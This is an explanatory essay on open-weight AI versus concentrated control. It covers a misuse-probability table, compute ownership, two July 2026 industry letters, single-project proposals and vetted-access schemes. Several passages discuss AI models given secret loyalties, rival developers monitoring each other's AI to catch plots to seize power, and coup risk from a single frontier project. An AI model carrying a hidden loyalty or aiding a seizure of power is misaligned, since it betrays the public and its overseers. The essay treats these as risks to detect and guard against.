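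Fortune (2026) reported that Sacks used the same case to argue that American models shouldn't refuse tasks that Chinese ones perform without trouble. That is reasonable for tasks a free model does equally well, since refusing them inconveniences defenders and hardly slows attackers. The argument doesn't apply to tasks that only the best closed models can do.

### If every holder has a 1% chance of misuse

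The case for restriction gets much of its appeal from a simple calculation. Suppose each holder of a dangerous model has an independent 1% chance each year of misusing it catastrophically. The chance that none of *n* holders does so in a year is 0.99ⁿ, so the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.99ⁿ.

| Holders | Chance of catastrophe in one year | Chance within ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 10% |
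| 3 | 3% | 26% |
| 10 | 10% | 63% |
| 100 | 63% | over 99.9% |

With open weights, millions of people could hold an advanced AI. If any one of them could use it to cause a catastrophe, the risk could be high even if almost all of them were trustworthy. For example, if each of a million people had an independent one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year, the chance of at least one that year would be about 63%.

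The table also shows that limiting the number of holders mostly gains time. Three holders over ten years are more dangerous than ten holders over two years, unless someone uses those ten years to reduce the risk from each holder.

This calculation leaves out defence. If wide access helped defenders stop 97% of the misuse that would otherwise succeed, each of a hundred holders would have a 0.03% chance of causing a catastrophe each year. Together they would be about as dangerous as three holders facing no defence. If defenders stopped 90%, the yearly risk would still be nearly 10%. Nobody has measured what share of misuse defenders would stop, but it is probably much higher for hacking than for engineered viruses.

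The model also leaves out any monitoring between holders. Naam wants developers to use their AI to check one another's, which could do a great deal to stop a plot to seize power, because such a plot takes time and leaves traces. Suppose each rival has an independent 50% chance of discovering and stopping a plot. A single holder has no rivals, so the yearly risk stays at 1%. With three holders, a plotter has to get past two rivals, so each holder's chance of success falls to 0.25% and the total risk to about 0.75%. With five holders, the total is about 0.3%.

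In this model of the risks, spreading advanced AI among more holders makes a seizure of power less likely but misuse by a terrorist more likely. The difference is whether rivals can see what a holder is doing. Companies that buy each other's products and hire each other's staff have some chance of noticing a secret loyalty in a rival's AI, but nobody is watching a person who runs a downloaded model at home.

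Finally, the table counts every catastrophe as equally bad. A hundred holders, each with a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year, would cause one a year on average, while three would cause 0.03. If misuse by one of the three did 33 times as much damage, the expected harm would be about the same. One holder among a hundred equals would meet resistance from the other ninety-nine, but a holder far ahead of everyone might take over a country and keep it. Someone who expects concentration to lead to a permanent dictatorship could therefore prefer many holders, even if they would cause more disasters. But a killer virus released by one of the hundred could do equally permanent damage, in which case misuse by one of the three would no longer be worse.

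The 1% figure is also made up, and real holders of advanced AI differ. A company with background checks and something to lose is probably less likely to release a virus than a random person on the internet, but it is much better placed to influence a government.

### Free models on rented chips

Open weights spread access to a model much better than they spread the capacity to run it at scale. Suppose each copy of a model needs eight chips to run. A business with 80 chips can run ten copies, while a cloud company with a million chips can run 125,000 and do 12,500 times as much work with the same model. Publishing a model doesn't change the fact that five companies own most of the world's AI computing power.

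If AI workers could do research or replace an army's staff, the number of copies someone could run would matter a great deal. A developer could publish its best model and still use its data centres to build the next one faster than anyone else. It could also stop publishing once it was far enough ahead, leaving the public with an ageing model and unable to afford a better one.

A person who runs a model privately can ask it about politics without the developer seeing the question or changing the answer. Researchers can search the model for secret loyalties. A downloaded model also keeps working if its developer or a government later decides to withdraw access. An order like the Commerce Department's in June 2026 could not have cut off a model already on thousands of private computers.

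Amodei sees a danger in the permanence of open weights, because once a developer has published them, nobody can take them back from anyone, including a terrorist. No technical fix can remove that danger entirely while fully preserving the protection that permanence gives other users. He mentions research by Anthropic and the company AE Studio on training models in separate modules, which could make open-weight models safer. If a developer could leave out the module with dangerous biological knowledge, people could download a model that was excellent at most tasks but useless for making weapons. A determined user might try to train the knowledge back in, so someone would have to test how hard that was.

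Open weights therefore protect well against dependence on one supplier and censorship by its owner, but much less well against someone who controls a huge AI workforce, unless other people can get computing power too.

### Two letters in four days

In late July 2026 the industry published two letters with seemingly opposite aims. Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model that performed almost as well as the best American models, prompted *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Reports suggested that American officials were considering banning American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. Four days later, employees of the leading developers published *Pacing the Frontier*, which Mowshowitz reproduces in full in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

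| | *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* | *Pacing the Frontier* |
|---|---|---|
| Date | 24 July | 28 July |
| Signers | 25 organisations at first, over 270 by 3 August | 1,224 employees at first, over 1,300 within days |
| Main request | Avoid premature restrictions on open models, and give start-ups and researchers more computing power | American support for an international effort to develop tools for slowing AI progress |
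| Main danger | A few providers control critical technology, and each is a single point of failure | AI research accelerates beyond people's ability to understand or control its results |
| Concession | Developers can't control weights after release | Nobody can easily predict how much AI progress will accelerate |

OpenAI endorsed both letters, though many news readers probably thought they came from rival camps. Google also signed the open-weights letter, which left Anthropic as the most prominent holdout, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). Amodei replied that Anthropic had never advocated banning open-weight models. He agreed that open weights increase competition, but he doubted that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He asked for mandatory safety tests on all sufficiently capable models, open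 or closed.

The signers had something to gain. Nvidia, Dell and Microsoft sell chips, servers or cloud services to people who run open models, and Anthropic sells access to closed ones. The open-weights letter also requires little of its signers. It recommends open models for everyday work while "reserving frontier-scale capability for genuine frontier problems", and it doesn't commit any company to publishing its best model.

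Employees took a greater personal risk by signing *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked for something that could slow their own companies. According to Fortune, the signers included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. In a tally that Mowshowitz reprints, based on LinkedIn's staff numbers, signers made up 9.8% of Anthropic's staff, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's, so they can't be said to speak for most of their colleagues. The letter asked only for the means to slow down, so people could sign it without wanting a slowdown yet.

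Scott (2026), in *Big Tech’s Debate Over “Open” and “Safe” AI Leaves Corporate Power Unquestioned*, argues that the letters are uncomfortably compatible because they point to a two-tier arrangement in which customisable models spread everywhere while the few companies at the frontier help write the rules for frontier AI. The criticism is fair, since neither letter addresses who should control the most capable models. But tools for pacing AI development could constrain those companies as well as empower them, if governments operate the tools and outsiders can see how.

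The requests could also conflict. A limit on how quickly developers may build more capable models would have to cover open-weight developers, or they would soon overtake everyone who obeyed it. The open-weights letter opposes that kind of restriction. Amodei's tests would formally treat open and closed models equally, but a company whose closed model fails can add filters and monitor its users, while a developer of open models can't do either and might have to keep the model unpublished.

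### Should there be a single project?

Some people would restrict all frontier development to one organisation. In 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a government programme like the Manhattan Project to build AGI. In 2023 a group of researchers proposed an international consortium that would be the only body in the world allowed to develop advanced AI.

A single project would have two advantages. It could stop work on a dangerous model without worrying that a domestic rival would finish first, and it would have only one set of models to guard. The second advantage could be considerable, since advanced AI stays in a few hands only if nobody can steal it. In *Paul Christiano*, an interview published by Patel (2026), Christiano, a former head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute who recently joined OpenAI's board, argues that companies should pause improvements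 to their algorithms until they can secure their models and research secrets. Otherwise, he fears, China could steal the most powerful AI in the middle of an intelligence explosion, and American companies would no longer be able to slow down.

Howard made a similar point about theft in 2023 but drew the opposite conclusion. He thought somebody would steal the models anyway, so keeping them secret would leave them with rich people and criminals. By either argument, a badly guarded project is hard to justify, because it would create a monopoly without keeping the dangerous model away from others.

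The main objection to a single project is that whoever controls it would have the means to seize power. Davidson and colleagues' three risk factors would all be easier to produce there, because no equally capable outsider could examine the project's models, and the person in charge would have the strongest AI in the world. Davidson and colleagues write that the risk of a coup is much higher with only one frontier project. They advise governments to avoid centralisation unless it is needed to reduce other risks, and to make any central project secure against coups from the start.

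Under that exception, they could support a central project if they thought misalignment or terrorism was the greater danger. A government following their advice would have to show that it couldn't get the same safety by imposing common rules on several companies.

Merging American companies would also leave foreign rivals in the race. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Alex Zhao, a research scientist at OpenAI, compared that race to the Manhattan Project and warned that fear of falling behind could lead governments to tolerate catastrophic risks. A president who ran the only American project might be more afraid of losing to China than any single company is now.

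An international project would be harder for one president to capture, since other governments would share control. But if most of its data centres were in one country, that country's army could seize them, and the other members would lose control despite the treaty. Spreading the machines over several countries, so that no member could run the largest models alone, would help protect against a seizure, but it would also slow the project and give thieves more sites to target.

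Slowing AI development doesn't require a monopoly, and people who fear superintelligence don't necessarily want a single authority to build it. In July 2026, for example, the AI Futures Project, a non-profit research group, proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040 while spreading power across more companies and countries (Axios' *First look* (2026)). The plan's greatest weakness is that it would need much more cooperation between rivals than a takeover by one government would.

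### Sharing access without publishing everything

A developer can let many independent people use a dangerous model without letting everyone download it. OpenAI's Trusted Access programme gives vetted defenders stronger capabilities and fewer restrictions, according to Open Source For You (2026). OpenAI admitted Hugging Face after the break-in, but access granted after an attack is of little use to a company that needed it during the attack.

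Hospitals, banks, universities and newspapers could apply for vetting before they need help, just as people who handle dangerous chemicals are vetted in advance. It is harder to settle who should decide. A developer that chooses its own vetted users can leave out critics and competitors, and a ministry can leave out the opposition. An independent body with published criteria and a right of appeal would be better. Having several developers run separate programmes would also help, because one refusal wouldn't be final. Vetted access also needs limits on what the developer can see, because an investigative reporter wouldn't ask a company's model for help with a story about that company if its executives could read the questions.

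Buying AI from several suppliers protects a government from a company that wants to control it, but does less to protect the public from the government. When Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its AI for two purposes, the Pentagon could easily get around the refusal because there were other suppliers. Legislators could partly fix this by requiring every supplier's military AI to refuse the same illegal orders, so that a president couldn't shop around for the most obedient product. Having several suppliers would also make it harder to plant a secret loyalty in all of the army's AI.

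Outside evaluators can spread knowledge about a model without spreading the model itself. Letting a few people examine a company's most capable AI creates much less risk of a stolen or misused virus design than releasing it publicly. The evaluators can also tell legislators how far ahead the company is and who gives the model its instructions. METR's critical review of Anthropic suggests that evaluators can stay independent, but so far they depend on the company's permission for access. Davidson and colleagues want legislatures as well as the executive to have their own technical staff. That would help in a dispute with a president, who could otherwise control every official able to understand the evidence.

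Konwinski wants a public research commons with its own computing power, leading models and enough money to attract good scientists. He thinks researchers should be able to work at the frontier without joining a secretive company, and that safety improves when more people can find mistakes. He doesn't expect the commons to match the largest companies' budgets. At $2 per chip per hour, $100 million would rent about 5,700 of Nvidia's H100 chips for a year. That is too few to compete with a frontier developer, but enough for many teams to test open-weight models for hidden goals or develop defences.

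If the commons built a frontier model, it would have to decide whether to release it, as any developer does. Konwinski rejects "openness at all costs", so he presumably wouldn't publish a model that could design a pandemic virus. The people who ran the commons would then hold dangerous capabilities that the public lacked. They would have less commercial reason than a company to exploit those capabilities, and a public charter could require them to answer to universities and a legislature instead of shareholders. But for most research on concentrated power, the commons would only need to test existing models. It could start immediately with open-weight models. To test models that companies keep to themselves, it would need their consent or a law granting access.
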